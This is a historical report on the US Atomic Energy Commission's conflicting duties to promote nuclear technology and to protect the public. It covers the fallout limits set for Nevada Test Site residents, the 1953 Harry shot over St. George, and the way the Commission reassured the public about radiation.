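# The Atomic Energy Commission as Promoter and Safety Regulator

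## What was the Atomic Energy Commission, and what did the law ask of it?

The United States Atomic Energy Commission was the civilian federal agency that ran the country's nuclear programme from January 1947 to January 1975. It built and tested nuclear weapons, owned the plants that made the material for them, and paid for much of the country's research on radiation. From 1954 it also promoted and licensed private nuclear power stations. Throughout this period, the Commission itself judged whether the radiation from this work was safe for the public. It therefore had a dual mandate, a legal duty both to advance a technology and to protect people from it.

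### What Congress handed over in 1946

The Commission inherited the Manhattan Project, the Army programme that had built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the President to transfer to the Commission "all atomic weapons and parts thereof", along with factories, laboratories, patents and technical papers. The Commission also became the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country. No private person could own these materials or a plant able to make them in bomb-sized quantities. The Commission could experiment with weapons freely, but it needed the President's consent at least once a year to manufacture them.

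The law gave the Commission control of information as well as materials. Congress defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. This data stayed secret until the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm national security. Anyone who passed it on with intent to injure the United States faced penalties up to death. The Federal Bureau of Investigation had to investigate the Commission's staff.

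Congress hoped that atomic energy would raise living standards and promote world peace, but in the law's declaration of policy it ranked both below "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security". Neither that declaration nor the list of five programmes that follows it mentions health and safety, which appear only in scattered later clauses. Congress directed the Commission to arrange research on "the protection of health during research and production activities". It also authorised the Commission to set whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable to protect health" or to reduce the danger of explosions. This gave the Commission a power but hardly a duty, since it decided for itself what was necessary. The section on weapons has no safety condition, and Congress gave no outside health agency authority to review what the Commission did.

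This arrangement seemed less strange at the time than it does now. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation written by staff historians of the Commission's successor agency, describes the fight over the 1946 bill as largely a struggle between civilian and military control. There was no private nuclear industry for a separate regulator to oversee. Most of the people who understood the hazards already worked inside the secret programme, and an outside reviewer would have needed access to the same secrets.

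### Who reported to whom

Five commissioners headed the agency. The President appointed them with the Senate's consent, for staggered five-year terms, and could remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street financier and one of the original five commissioners, returned in 1953 as chairman and held the post through the worst of the fallout disputes. A general manager under the commissioners ran the agency from day to day.

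| Office | Its work | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Five commissioners | Policy, decided by majority vote | The President |
| General manager | Daily operations | The commissioners |
| Division of Military Application | Developing and testing weapons, under a director from the armed forces | The general manager |
| Division of Biology and Medicine | Research on the health effects of radiation | The general manager |
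| Division of Operational Safety (1960s) | Safety in the Commission's own operations, including weapons tests | The general manager |
| Field offices | Contracts and local operations | The general manager |
| Contractors | Running laboratories and plants | The field offices |

Congress named four divisions in 1946: research, production, engineering and military application. The Commission itself added the Division of Biology and Medicine, as Mazuzan and Walker note. So the people who tested bombs and the people who studied radiation's effects on the body had the same boss, and their disagreements went to officials whose first legal obligation was to defence.

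Few of the scientists were government employees. The Commission kept the Manhattan Project's practice of hiring companies and universities to run its sites. The University of California operated the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State. Much health research also depended on Commission money. This gave the agency leverage over the people best able to criticize it, though it did not always use that leverage. Several scientists who testified to Congress in 1957 praised the Commission for sponsoring independent work without pressing for results that supported its position.

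The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives, oversaw the Commission. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party. Congress sent the committee every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy, gave it the power to summon witnesses and documents, and required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". Mazuzan and Walker call it a powerful and sometimes highly critical watchdog. Its oversight mattered most before 1954, when nearly everything the Commission did was secret and few other outsiders could see it.

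But the Joint Committee wanted atomic energy to succeed as much as the Commission did. Its chairman in 1954, Sterling Cole, told the House that the new Act should give "a material and substantive start in law to a new atomic industry". A committee with that aim could criticize the Commission harshly for delay or incompetence and still share its assumptions about risk.

### What the 1954 Act added

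By the early 1950s engineers knew how to generate electricity with a reactor, and manufacturers and power companies wanted to take part, but the law barred private firms from owning reactors. Members of the Joint Committee also warned that the Soviet Union would gain a great psychological advantage if it developed peaceful uses of atomic energy first. In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers share material for peaceful purposes, and two months later he asked Congress for a new law.

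In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress kept defence as the "paramount objective" and kept nuclear fuel under government ownership. It let private companies build and own reactors under licence from the Commission. It also gave the Commission the new task of encouraging "widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy", as far as defence and "the health and safety of the public" allowed.

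The new Act gave safety a much firmer place than the 1946 Act had. The Commission could write rules for the design, location and operation of reactors. An applicant had to supply enough information for the Commission to find that the plant would give "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate". For reactors meant to demonstrate that nuclear power was practical, it told the Commission to impose only the "minimum amount" of regulation that would meet its obligations, and to favour projects likely to bring major advances. The same section of the Act therefore told the Commission both to protect the public and to limit regulation.

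Legislators spent little time on the difficulty. Mazuzan and Walker found hardly any discussion of health and safety, or attempt to say what the dangers were, in the record of the bill. Legislators mostly debated ownership of fuel, patents and the risk of private monopoly. Congress left safety standards to the Commission's experts, and neither the administration nor the Joint Committee seemed very worried about whether the agency could handle them.

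### Two conflicts

The statutes left the Commission with two conflicts, and they differ in ways that matter for judging it.

The Commission assessed its own conduct in weapons testing. It exploded the bombs, controlled most of the information about the debris and told people downwind whether to worry. It needed no licence for any of this, because the licensing rules in both Acts applied to a "person", which Congress defined to exclude the Commission. Nobody could therefore demand a licensing hearing before a test. After a test, Congress let the Commission settle claims for injury or property damage of up to $5,000 if the claimant applied in writing within a year of the incident. Cancers caused by radiation take years to appear, so this procedure suited claims for broken windows or dead livestock far better than claims for illness.

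When the Commission licensed reactors, it was judging plants that belonged to others and that it also hoped to see built. Anyone whose interest a licence might affect could ask for a hearing, and the courts could review the result. The pressure on the Commission came more from the wish for a successful industry than from military urgency, and it led to separate disputes over licensing.

People saw the problem at the time. In 1957 Walter Selove, a physicist speaking for the Federation of American Scientists, told a Joint Committee hearing that decisions felt to be necessary for weapons might "conflict with and unduly influence" decisions about fallout hazards. He accused nobody of lying and praised the Commission's measurements, but he asked for an independent group of scientists to evaluate them. His complaint described a structural conflict of interest, meaning one that an organisation's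 assigned duties and rewards create even when its staff are honest.

Suppression is a separate and more serious charge. In this report, it means withholding, delaying or altering a finding for reasons other than its scientific merit. An official who rejects a study because its sample is too small, and says so, is practicing ordinary scientific criticism, even if he is wrong and the rejection suits his employer. He is suppressing the study if he shelves it because it would alarm the public. The two can look identical from outside, so this history relies heavily on internal letters and minutes.

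Military secrecy is a harder case. Willard Libby, a chemist and commissioner, acknowledged in 1957 that security concerns had sometimes delayed the publication of fallout data, and analysis of bomb debris can indeed reveal how a bomb works. Such delays still meet the definition, whether or not they were justified, because security is not a scientific reason.

### Fallout, and how to measure it

A nuclear explosion splits uranium or plutonium into dozens of lighter radioactive substances. If the fireball touches or nearly touches the ground, it sucks up soil, and the radioactive material condenses on the soil particles. The larger particles fall within hours or days, mostly within a few hundred miles of the test, and are called local fallout. Finer debris travels much further, and debris that reaches the stratosphere can take years to come down, all around the world. Local fallout is far more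 intense, but much of its radioactivity decays quickly.

Radioactive debris can harm people from outside or inside the body. Gamma rays, which resemble X-rays, come off debris on the ground, on roofs or on clothes and pass through people nearby. Documents of the time measure exposure to gamma rays and X-rays in roentgens (R), based on how strongly the rays ionise air, that is, knock electrons off its atoms. A milliroentgen (mR) is a thousandth of a roentgen. In the late 1940s the National Committee on Radiation Protection, an unofficial body of American experts, settled on 0.3 R a week as the most a radiation worker should receive over the whole body.

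The roentgen measures the radiation arriving at a place, while the rad measures the energy absorbed by each gram of tissue. One hundred rads equal 1 gray, the modern unit. For gamma rays from outside the body, 1 roentgen delivers roughly 1 rad to soft tissue, so people often used the two units interchangeably.

That shortcut fails for radioactive material in food. Many fission products emit beta particles, which are too weak to reach the inner organs from outside the body but damage nearby tissue once a person has swallowed the source. Scientists had known about the danger of internal sources since the 1920s, when women who licked their brushes to a point while painting watch dials with radium fell ill and died.

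Iodine-131 is the most important internal hazard around the Nevada site. It settles on pasture, passes into the milk of cows that graze there, and collects in the thyroid of anyone who drinks the milk. Laboratories report the amount in milk in picocuries. A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, or about two atoms decaying every minute; papers from the 1950s and 1960s call it a "micromicrocurie". The unit measures radioactivity rather than dose. To convert picocuries per litre to rads, a scientist has to know how much milk a person drank and for how long, what share of the iodine reached the thyroid, and how much the thyroid weighs. Children are most at risk because an infant's thyroid weighs about a tenth of an adult's, so the same amount of iodine deposits its energy in far less tissue and gives a higher dose.

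A gamma meter in the street cannot measure the dose a child gets from milk, so a town could record a modest reading in roentgens while its children's thyroids absorbed a much larger dose. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so only about a thousandth of it remains after eighty days, and nobody can test the milk later.

Scientists disagreed throughout the Commission's existence about how much harm small doses of radiation cause. Mazuzan and Walker report that scientists at the 1957 hearings agreed that even small doses caused some genetic damage, but disagreed about whether there was a threshold below which radiation did not cause cancer. The linear no-threshold model is the assumption that no such threshold exists and that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Under this assumption, a dose that poses very little risk to any one person will still cause some cancers if enough people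 receive it.

### From Nevada to the end of the Commission

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in January 1950 President Harry Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. The weapons laboratories wanted a test site closer than the Pacific. On 27 January 1951 an Air Force bomber dropped a small bomb over the Nevada desert, the first test there. About a hundred open-air explosions followed at the site over the next eleven years. In May 1953 the Commission told the residents of St. George, Utah, more than a hundred miles away, to stay indoors because of fallout from a test.

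In March 1954 a hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat at least eighty miles away, and fallout became a worldwide controversy. Congress passed the second Atomic Energy Act that August. The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 and resumed in 1961. A 1963 treaty moved American tests underground, but some still leaked radioactive material. By then the Commission's licensing work was growing, and in the later 1960s utilities ordered dozens of large reactors. In 1974 Congress voted to divide the Commission, which closed in January 1975.

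## Who decided how much fallout the people near the Nevada Test Site could receive?

The Commission set the limits itself, with advice from outside radiation experts. The officials who ran the tests decided whether it was safe to fire, and no health agency could stop a shot.

There was little time to prepare for the first explosions. In December 1950 American troops were retreating in Korea, and the Commission's test site at Eniwetok Atoll in the Pacific looked vulnerable and expensive. The National Security Council's *Memorandum for the President* (1950) cited "outstanding advantages" in testing on the continent. President Truman approved the Nevada site on 18 December, the date of the memorandum, and the first bomb went off less than six weeks later. According to Anders, Holl and colleagues (1983), in *The United States Nuclear Weapon Program*, an official Energy Department history, Nevada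 appealed to the Commission partly because testing there posed fewer radiation hazards to Americans than testing at the other sites it considered.

### The same weekly rate, averaged over longer periods

The first test series, in early 1951, had a limit for test staff but apparently none for residents. Dunning's *Radiological Safety for the Nevada Test Site*, a Commission brochure from about 1957, lists the later limits, all of them for gamma radiation from outside the body.

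| Date | Limit for residents | Most they could receive in one day | Who set or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1951 | 0.3 R a week | 0.3 R | Jangle Feasibility Committee |
| July 1951 | 0.3 R a week, averaged over up to 10 weeks | 3 R | Jangle Feasibility Committee |
| 1952 | 3 R in any 10 weeks | 3 R | A committee of medical and X-ray specialists |
| 1953 | 3.9 R in 13 weeks, "whenever possible" | 3.9 R | The Commission |
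| 1954 | 3.9 R in a year | 3.9 R | The committee reviewing the Nevada site |

The Jangle Feasibility Committee, a group of academics, weapons scientists and Commission officials, met to decide whether the Commission could safely explode a bomb underground in the United States. It started from 0.3 R a week, the accepted limit for radiation workers. The limits of 1952 and 1953 allowed the same average weekly rate, but the averaging period changed. That matters a great deal for fallout because much of the dose arrives in the first few days. In May 1951 a town could receive 0.3 R in a day. Two years later it could receive thirteen times as much in a day, provided it received no more for the rest of the quarter.

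John Bugher, the physician who directed the Division of Biology and Medicine, knew the objection to this averaging. In *Interpretation of the Standards of Radiological Exposure* (1953), he explained that injury to the exposed person's own body depended markedly on the rate of exposure. The National Committee on Radiation Protection therefore wanted a lower total when most of the exposure came quickly. Geneticists, he wrote, tended to think that only the total mattered, which would make averaging harmless.

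Between May and July 1951, the Jangle committee also raised its limit on radioactivity in the air from 1 microcurie per cubic metre to 100. Dunning gives no reason for the change. The committee dropped the air limit in January 1954, saying it had only been a way to estimate gamma rays at ground level. That explanation seems incomplete, because the original rule had a separate clause for particles of about 5 microns or less, which are small enough to breathe in.

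Britain and Canada also had doubts about the 3.9 R standard. At a conference in the spring of 1953, their representatives would not endorse it and suggested a ceiling of 0.9 R in any one week. Bugher reported this to the commissioners on 13 May, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 862* (1953). He said the allies did not think the standard endangered the limited number of workers at the site, but thought it inadvisable to apply it generally. Bugher replied that the Nevada tests could not be run under the lower ceiling without major changes in procedure. He added that the evidence increasingly favoured 3.9 R, though the minutes do not record what the evidence was.

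### Shot Harry

By then the 1953 series had been running for two months. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Operation UPSHOT-KNOTHOLE* (2021) lists eleven tests that spring, seven of them on towers 100 to 300 feet high. Los Alamos needed data for a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry, so the test group allowed larger explosions than usual. On 25 April a shot called Simon had considerably exceeded its predicted yield. Officials put up roadblocks and washed contaminated cars. A day later a rainstorm brought debris down around Troy, New York. Bugher estimated the highest potential dose there at 2 R.

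On 19 May the Commission fired Harry, a 32-kiloton bomb on a 300-foot tower, and the cloud passed over St. George, Utah. Two days later, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 865* (1953), Bugher reported that the fallout recorded in the St. George area was "as high as 6 r". He thought it highly probable that nobody had exceeded the permitted maximum, because the townspeople had been advised to stay indoors from nine until noon.

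A reader can check that sort of estimate with a simple rule. Mixed fission products decay so that the dose rate falls roughly as time to the power −1.2, counting time from the explosion. Each sevenfold increase in time cuts the rate about tenfold. Adding up all the future exposure from a given moment gives

dose still to come = 5 × hours since the explosion × dose rate at that hour.

The 5 appears because integrating a power of −1.2 leaves a power of −0.2 and requires dividing by 0.2, which is the same as multiplying by 5. *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (Knapp, 1963), a Commission staff paper, quotes a reading of 16 mR per hour 36 hours after Harry in the St. George milkshed, the district that supplied the town's milk. This gives 5 × 36 × 16 = 2,880 mR, or about 2.9 R.

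This figure leaves out the first 36 hours. If the debris arrived five hours after the shot, the same law gives a total of about 4.3 R, a third of it received before anyone took the reading. On the other hand, the formula assumes that a person stands in an open field forever. Even under a strict −1.2 law, a third of the 2.9 R would arrive more than a year after the test, and in practice rain and wind would have carried some of the debris away.

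Dunning's brochure sets out the allowances the Commission was making by 1957. The Commission used a slightly steeper decay after the first week to account for weathering. It also took a quarter off for shelter, assuming that people spent twelve hours a day in a wooden house that blocked half the gamma rays. The shelter allowance brings 2.9 R down to about 2.2 R.

The third allowance was for recovery, since the body repairs some radiation damage. Dunning assumed that half of it was gone after about four weeks. He called the dose adjusted for decay, shelter and recovery the "effective biological dose". In his example, fallout arrives three hours after the explosion and gives 10 R per hour. The simple formula yields 150 R, while Dunning's effective dose is 67 R. The same rules would put the Harry reading below 1 R at any one time.

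Dunning acknowledged that genetic changes and shortened lives might not follow this pattern of repair. The recovery allowance made more sense for radiation sickness, which depends on how much damage the body has at one time. He used it to decide when to evacuate a town. The criteria did not call for evacuation below 30 R of effective dose. Between 30 and 50 R, they called for it only if it would spare people at least 15 R. The 3.9 R limit allowed for shelter and weathering but not for recovery.

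St. George was within the limit by Knapp's figure of 2.2 R, and would still have been within it at about 3.2 R if the first day and a half were included. Bugher's figure of 6 R is harder to judge. If it was an open-field total, subtracting a quarter leaves 4.5 R, which is over the limit. Halving it, as Knapp did to estimate what people received on average, gives 3 R, which is under. Whether the town was within the limit therefore depended on which instrument reading and which correction an official chose, and the margin was small either way.

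One inhabited place, a Nevada motor court called Riverside Cabins with about 15 people, fairly clearly exceeded the limit that year. Dunning gives an open-field total of 15 R there. The Commission's public estimate for its residents was 7 to 8 R.

These calculations did not include fallout that people swallowed, such as iodine in milk. Bugher wrote in September 1953 that where gamma exposure stayed within the limit, he had no evidence of any need for concern about breathing fallout or drinking it in water, but he did not mention milk.

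### Who could postpone a shot

The day after the Harry test, Commissioner Eugene Zuckert, a lawyer, asked what rules determined when the test group fired. The commissioners did not have the answer ready. At the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 864* (1953), more than two years after the first Nevada test, they requested a statement of the criteria.

The next day, Alvin Graves, the Los Alamos physicist in charge of firing, explained the rules for postponing a shot. He would not fire if winds between 30,000 and 45,000 feet blew towards St. George and Bunkerville, if the winds would focus the blast on Las Vegas, or if forecasters expected rain near the site. The staff also plotted the cloud's likely path and postponed the shot if they expected rain along it. They reviewed the forecasts until half an hour before firing. Graves said that nobody had written these rules down but that the test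 group had followed them rigidly. The cloud from shot Harry had nonetheless reached St. George.

Marion Boyer, the general manager, asked Graves whether a group running behind schedule was more likely to take chances. Graves said no, but acknowledged that people could misjudge things at the end of a very tiring series. Zuckert and Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Commission, said that populated areas had escaped serious fallout partly by luck, and Bugher and Graves agreed. Bugher said that a heavy rainstorm within three hours of a shot could bring down many roentgens per hour. If that happened over Salt Lake City, the authorities could only keep people indoors.

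The commissioners asked for every effort to avoid more fallout over St. George, but they left the decision to fire with the people running the experiment.

### The eleventh shot

The day before Harry, the commissioners had agreed to add a bomb with an unusually high yield to the series. The chairman, Gordon Dean, worried about fallout on distant towns, according to the minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 863* (1953). Graves gave a good technical answer. An aircraft would drop the bomb, which would explode more than a thousand feet up and so throw up far less soil than a tower shot. Because it was the last shot of the series, the group could also wait for ideal weather.

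After the Harry shot, Zuckert was no longer content. At the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 866* (1953) on 22 May, he said the Commission must be ready to study an alternative to Nevada because, in the public's current mood, "a single illogical and unforeseeable incident" could end testing in the United States. Smyth saw no great danger in the new shot but was concerned about public relations. Zuckert pointed out that the letter asking President Eisenhower to release the extra nuclear material left out how big the bomb would be.

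Dean then wrote to Lewis Strauss, at that time the President's special assistant on atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Memorandum on Proposed Eleventh Shot* (1953) describes the bomb's energy release as high but gives no figure. Dean argued that the shot carried less risk than many of the tower shots and that moving it to Eniwetok could take three months, which might delay the hydrogen bomb tests planned for 1954. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 871* (1953) record that the President had approved the shot by 27 May.

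On 9 June Zuckert sent the other commissioners a memorandum, quoted by Anders and colleagues, asking for a full review of "the highly interrelated public relations and safety problems" in Nevada. When the commissioners discussed fallout that spring, they often expressed worry about people's exposure and about people's reaction to it in the same sentence. Deaths among sheep near the site had added to both worries.

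### The committee that reviewed the site

Carroll Tyler, who managed the Commission office responsible for Nevada, proposed a study of the site's future before the 1953 test series began, although Anders and colleagues present the review as a response to that year's fallout. Tyler's *Study of Operational Future* listed the questions the review should answer, including whether the site's limitations would "dictate its abandonment in favor of a more suitable site". The group had an agenda for a meeting in January 1953, and the events of that spring made its work urgent.

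Tyler chaired the committee, and most of its members came from the organisations whose tests it was reviewing. That September they included Graves, the director of Los Alamos, a representative of the Sandia weapons laboratory, an Air Force colonel, Bugher and the head of the Commission's information office. A Public Health Service scientist and a Weather Bureau meteorologist came from civilian agencies outside the Commission.

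In an unusually candid paper on exposure limits, Bugher argued that people living nearby should have a lower limit than workers, because workers accept their exposure voluntarily while people nearby become exposed "through no desire of their own" and include pregnant women and small children. Until then, both groups had the same limit. British, Canadian and American experts had agreed in the spring that the limit for large populations might be reduced as much as tenfold.

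Bugher started from the workers' rate, a little over 15 R a year. Dividing it by 10 would have given about 1.5 R. He divided it by 5, which gives 3 R, and then raised the result to 3.9 R because the Commission had "already operated at a slightly different figure". This made the actual factor 4. He conceded that a considerable number of authorities might think that factor too low.

He also wrote that there was "no threshold to significant injury in this field". His limit was a judgement about acceptable risk, and he did not claim that exposures below it were harmless. It was still stricter than the old rule, since residents could now receive in a year what they had previously been allowed in thirteen weeks. Bugher noted that this generally implied one test series a year.

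In February 1954 the committee recommended keeping the Nevada site. The commissioners let planning for the next series go ahead but consulted two advisory committees before giving final approval. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Use of the Nevada Proving Grounds* (1954) reprints both replies. The General Advisory Committee, which advised on weapons and scientific policy under the physicist Isidor Rabi, knew of "no substitute for tests on the continental site". The Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine also supported Nevada, because speed in developing weapons was "essential to national survival". It accepted that this meant some immediate and long-term risks, and said the Commission should acknowledge them "frankly and publicly".

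The two committees had one substantive disagreement, over whether to cap the number of shots. The medical advisers wanted at most ten a year, normally including no more than three high-yield tower shots. Rabi's committee wanted the number to depend on the laboratories' needs. The staff sided with Rabi, and the final criteria contain no cap.

The criteria limited bombs to 1 kiloton at the surface, 25 kilotons on a 300-foot tower, 50 on a 500-foot tower, and 80 for an air drop whose fireball stayed clear of the ground. Harry, at 32 kilotons on a 300-foot tower, would have exceeded the limit. Under the criteria, everyone involved was also to accept postponements of marginal shots. The commissioners approved the paper, and with it the continued use of Nevada, on 30 June 1954, as recorded in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1012* (1954).

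### "Part of the facts of life"

The next test series opened in February 1955 with better precautions. The Commission planned fourteen shots, nine of them below 10 kilotons on towers of 400 to 500 feet. It also gave the Public Health Service sole responsibility for monitoring outside the site, which brought health officers into the small towns downwind. These officers worked under an agreement with the Commission, the organisation they were monitoring. They took the readings, but the Division of Biology and Medicine wrote the safety criteria, and the Test Manager, under the weapons division, decided how to apply them. The commissioners approved this division of labour on 11 February, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1060* (1955). They also decided not to announce the criteria in a press release, but to give them to reporters who asked.

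Within days, the new caution had put the series a week behind schedule. Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee, wrote to ask whether Nevada was still worth using for anything but very small bombs. A weather scientist had told him that only about one day in twenty-five met all the criteria. Anderson said he did not want to take risks with public health, but he argued that if the criteria were necessary, the larger shots might keep to a better schedule in the Pacific.

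The commissioners discussed his letter on 23 February and later put the transcript into the record instead of ordinary minutes. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955), Strauss, by then chairman, said he had been unenthusiastic about testing in Nevada since the spring of 1953. He said that if the decision were his alone, he would load the two largest bombs on a ship and fire them at Eniwetok. That might take 60 or 90 days, he said, but at the present rate firing them in Nevada might take as long. He added that clouds heading east went over St. George, "which they apparently always plaster".

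Willard Libby thought that moving the tests to the Pacific would set the weapons programme back a lot. People had to learn to live with the facts of life, he said, and "part of the facts of life are fallout". Strauss replied that this was all right if you didn't live next door to it. "Or live under it," added Kenneth Nichols, the general manager. Thomas Murray, an engineer on the Commission, insisted that nothing must interfere with the test series. He suggested telling Anderson that they would look for another site, perhaps in Alaska, where someone had once mentioned Point Barrow. When the men tried to recall the largest bomb they had exploded in Nevada, they guessed between 70 and 80 kilotons before Nichols settled on 58.

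It would be unfair to judge the Commission's policy by an unguarded conversation. Libby also said that he did not want radioactivity falling on people's necks, and the delays that annoyed everyone showed that the test group was obeying the new rules. The argument for Nevada was also serious, because the Commission and the Defense Department believed that testing there had already sped up weapons development by at least a year. By 1955 the chairman doubted that Nevada was still saving time on the larger shots, but he went along with the majority. Nobody at the table had the job of speaking for the people downwind, and according to the transcript, no one asked what dose St. George had received so far. The Commission fired another 24 shots in Nevada in 1957, with the off-site limit still at 3.9 R.

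## How did the Commission come to treat reassurance as part of its job?

In 1948 David Bradley, a physician who had monitored radioactivity at the 1946 bomb tests on Bikini Atoll, published a best-selling book about its dangers. The Commission and the military tried to calm the fears that he and other critics had raised, according to *I'm Not Afraid of the A-Bomb*, a History Matters teaching page about an Army captain's article on the subject. The same year, Admiral William Parsons suggested looking for a test site inside the United States. *Origins of the Nevada Test Site* (Fehner and Gosling, 2000) reports that one advantage would be to teach the public that the bomb was "not such a horrible thing" that the country had to test it 5,000 miles away. Even before anyone had chosen Nevada, therefore, some officials saw reassurance as a reason to test at home.

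On 19 December 1950, the day after President Truman approved the site, officials from the Commission and the State and Defense Departments met to plan the publicity. They hoped to "make the atom routine in the continental United States" and agreed that the most important idea to get across was "making the public feel at home with neutrons trotting around". Two weeks later Carroll Tyler, who was to manage the first tests, recommended a matter-of-fact tone. He thought that if the Commission repeated too often that everyone was safe, people would start to wonder.

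At this stage the Commission wanted to tell the public more about radiation than the military did. Its draft press release had a full page on radiation safety, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to remove every reference to radioactive danger. Two of the experts who had reviewed the hazards, including the physicist Enrico Fermi, did not want the release to name them. Gordon Dean, the Commission's chairman, argued for the longer version, but the release issued on 11 January 1951 omitted the safety page.

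That day it also issued a handbill to people near the site. *Warning* (Johnson, 1951) said health authorities had determined that "no danger" from the tests "may be expected outside the limits" of the bombing range. The previous August, according to Fehner and Gosling, Fermi, Edward Teller and other experts had concluded that they did not expect the tests to kill or hurt anyone, but that people might receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe". For the worst case, Fermi suggested warning residents to stay indoors and take showers. A few days before the handbill came out, a Commission physician, Charles Dunham, told Dean that heavy rain soon after a large shot could cause minor skin burns in a populated area.

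The handbill fairly summarized what the experts expected, if "danger" meant immediate injury. But it didn't mention that a dose above the accepted limit was possible, or include the simple advice that would have reduced the dose.

By 1957 the Commission had a formal public information programme. *Public Education and Information Plan for 1957 Nevada Tests* (Foster, 1957) listed its aims: to explain why the tests were necessary, to get the public's help in avoiding hazards, to give adequate information, and to "allay unfounded fear of damage or injury". The Test Manager was responsible for public statements during the series, and only the Office of Test Information in Las Vegas, whose director reported to him, could issue them. When someone on the site received more than the permitted radiation dose, the staff told this office, which considered whether the public needed to know.

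The rules for the surrounding towns were more open. The office could announce any off-site reading, and reporters, state health officials and residents could ask for them. The staff also arranged meetings with local doctors and veterinarians. These were real services, but the official responsible for completing the tests also decided which fears about them were unfounded.

### The 1955 booklet

Early in 1955 the Commission told people living near the Nevada Test Site, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." The advice appeared in its booklet *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region* (1955). Much of the booklet is sensible. The Commission explained the flash, the blast and the fallout, admitted that cattle and horses had suffered radiation burns, and listed where residents could find a radiation monitor. It also repeated John Bugher's point that residents, unlike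 workers, had not chosen their exposure.

The Commission sounded more confident about safe doses than its own experts were. It told residents that a person could receive 0.3 R a week for an indefinite number of years "without hazard", and that the body repaired the effects of low doses almost as fast as radiation produced them. But Mazuzan and Walker recount that the National Committee on Radiation Protection, which had settled on that limit, had dropped the term "tolerance dose" in the late 1940s because it implied that lower doses were harmless. The committee acknowledged that people might suffer harm below the limit, and Bugher had taken the same view in 1953. In April 1956 the international radiation committee cut the limit for workers by two-thirds.

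The Commission also told residents that fallout above low levels was "extremely unlikely" in any occupied community. The Test Manager's message at the front of the booklet is dated February 1955, the same month Strauss made his remark about clouds always plastering St. George.

Many people in the region owned Geiger counters for uranium prospecting. The Commission warned them that fallout could push a counter past the top of its scale, 20 mR per hour, and still be "far from hazardous". Whether this was true depended on the time of the reading. By the decay rule applied earlier to St. George, 20 mR per hour two hours after a shot implies a further 200 mR, which is minor. Thirty-six hours after a shot, the same reading implies 3.6 R in the open, almost a full year's limit. A counter still off its scale the next evening was a good reason to call a monitor, but the Commission simply told residents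 not to let reports of off-scale counters bother them.

### Making a dose sound small

Willard Libby, who did most of the Commission's public speaking on fallout, said in 1955 that exposure could be 15,000 times greater without endangering the health of people then living. The physicist and writer Ralph Lapp later quoted this to Congress as an example of a reckless claim. Libby's claim could only have been true, if at all, of the average exposure for the whole country. St. George had received at least 2 R from a single test in 1953, and 15,000 times that is 30,000 R. According to the Commission's booklet, a dose of 400 R kills half of those exposed.

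In July 1956, after the National Academy of Sciences published a major study of radiation, the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) prepared an analysis for a White House committee. It cited the Academy's estimate that the average American would receive about 0.1 R from fallout in 30 years if testing continued at the same rate. A national average is a reasonable way to estimate the genetic burden on a country but a poor guide to exposure in a place like Riverside Cabins, where the Commission's own estimate for a single spring was at least seventy times as high.

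Comparisons with natural radiation had a similar weakness. In the 1955 booklet, the Commission told residents that natural radiation "in some cases equals eight-tenths of one roentgen a year". The Academy put the average American's natural exposure at 4.3 R by the age of 30, or about 0.14 R a year, so the Commission had picked a level more than five times the average. Even a low estimate for St. George, 2.2 R, equals about fifteen years of natural exposure at the average rate.

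The Commission also compared fallout with medical X-rays, saying that people willingly received much more radiation from them. This was correct for the country as a whole, and the Academy thought doctors should use X-rays more sparingly. But patients agree to X-rays and expect to benefit from them. Alfred Sturtevant, a geneticist at the California Institute of Technology, made this point about consent in 1957, when officials compared fallout with the risks of driving and swimming. Neither comparison covered radioactive iodine in milk, which the 1955 booklet does not mention.

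Officials sometimes treated a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing was wrong. In January 1953 the Commission told Congress that the only potential hazard to people from radioactive strontium in cattle was swallowing bone splinters in meat. Strontium-90, a fission product with a half-life of about 29 years, behaves like calcium, so it passes into milk and collects in bone. Martin Biles, director of the Division of Operational Safety, gave the official explanation in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Reply to Questions Raised by Dr. Isbin* (1969). He wrote that early measurements in fetal bones were so low that nobody saw a reason to hurry into wide monitoring. The Commission began measuring strontium in milk, the most important route into the body, in late 1953 and early 1954, after it had told Congress there was only one hazard. The first results were also low.

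The mistake looks more like overconfidence than concealment. Mazuzan and Walker report that later in 1953 the Commission concluded from studies of nuclear war that strontium-90 appeared to be the critical long-range hazard. But the habit of reassurance continued. In the same 1969 letter, Biles wrote that "disorders or even malignancies of the thyroid are not fatal". Doctors can cure most thyroid cancers, but some are fatal.

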